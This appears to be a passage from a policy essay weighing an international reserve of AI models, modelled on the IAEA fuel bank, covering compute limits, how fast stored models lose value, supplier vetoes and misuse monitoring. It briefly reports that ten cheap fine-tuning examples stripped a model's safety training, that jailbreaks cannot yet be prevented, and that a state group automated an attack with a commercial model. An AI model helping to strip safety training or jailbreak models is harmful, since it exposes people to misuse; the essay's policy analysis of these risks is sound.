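Members would agree not to train models above a set limit and would let inspectors check their largest data centres. The limit would need regular tightening because, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues, the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a country that gave up a $1.1 billion training run in 2026 could get the same result for about $110 million in 2028.

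Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing about Atoms for Peace, instead suggest "if-then commitments", which let development continue until tests find a dangerous capability the parties defined beforehand. These commitments target the danger more directly than a limit on compute does, but only if the tests are reliable.

Users of the reserve would also promise not to copy its models or use them for attacks. They could not retrain the models freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which ten training examples costing less than $0.20 compromised a model's safety training.

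#### How fast it would go stale

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the steel cylinders in Kazakhstan will need replacing long before the uranium does. A stored AI model also stays physically intact, but it soon becomes easy to replace. If the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of *k* each year, the time it takes to halve is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln k}\ \text{years}$$

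*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the cost of running AI models fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year from 2021 to 2025, with about 40-fold typical of mid-range tests. The cost halves about every four months at the 9-fold rate, every ten weeks at the 40-fold rate and every five weeks at the 900-fold rate. Because these rates measure past running costs, they are only a rough guide to how quickly a new model loses its value as insurance.

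The gap between closed and open models is a more direct measure. Abecassis and colleagues estimate it at about three months for some capabilities and more than six months in general. After that, a member could download a comparable model for free. The reserve would therefore need new deposits at least every few months, whereas the IAEA could fill its fuel bank once and leave it alone.

### Whether the bargain would hold

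#### A supplier's veto

If the reserve needed frequent deposits, the supplier could quietly defeat the guarantee by withholding new models until the stored ones were outdated. It would not have to seize the reserve or block a release. The IAEA avoided a similar problem by insisting on uranium without supplier conditions, but it had to secure those terms for only one stock.

Storing the weights outside the United States would help only partly, because the June order also covered transfers between and within foreign countries, and the company risked criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. American developers would need an advance licence for both the deposit and its later release, and the US government could revoke that licence. Once the weights were in another country, however, the government could not physically prevent their use.

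A reserve of chips running open models would avoid the problem of new deposits. It could have included Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. Such a reserve is probably the most practical version, although members could already download the models and would gain only somewhere to run them.

#### Misuse by recipients

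The reserve could not safely hand over model weights, so it would have to run the models on its own machines and watch for misuse. Even that would not be fully secure. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. RUSI notes that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

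Monitoring would also deter some of the most important users. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. If the reserve did the same, a government checking its own networks would leave a record of their weaknesses with an international body. The reserve would need the power to cut off anyone who misused it, so members could still lose access, though common rules would govern that decision instead of Washington.

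#### States that want capability for its own sake

After the June order, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, framed national security as a matter of the country's own AI capability. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Guaranteed access to foreign AI would not satisfy the ambition to build it at home, just as guaranteed fuel did not satisfy Iran.

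Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order could convince foreign governments not to rely on American AI. Europe learned a similar lesson about American uranium in 1978, when it already had two enrichment consortia of its own. It has no comparable alternative in frontier AI, which makes a reserve more useful to European users. It also makes a European promise of restraint less valuable to everyone else, because a country that cannot build a frontier model gives up little by promising not to build one.

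The developers closest to building the most dangerous systems are in the United States and China. They would be the suppliers of an AI reserve and already have models and compute, so guaranteed access would give them no reason to stop. Nuclear suppliers faced an easier problem, because they already had nuclear weapons and were trying to restrain their customers.
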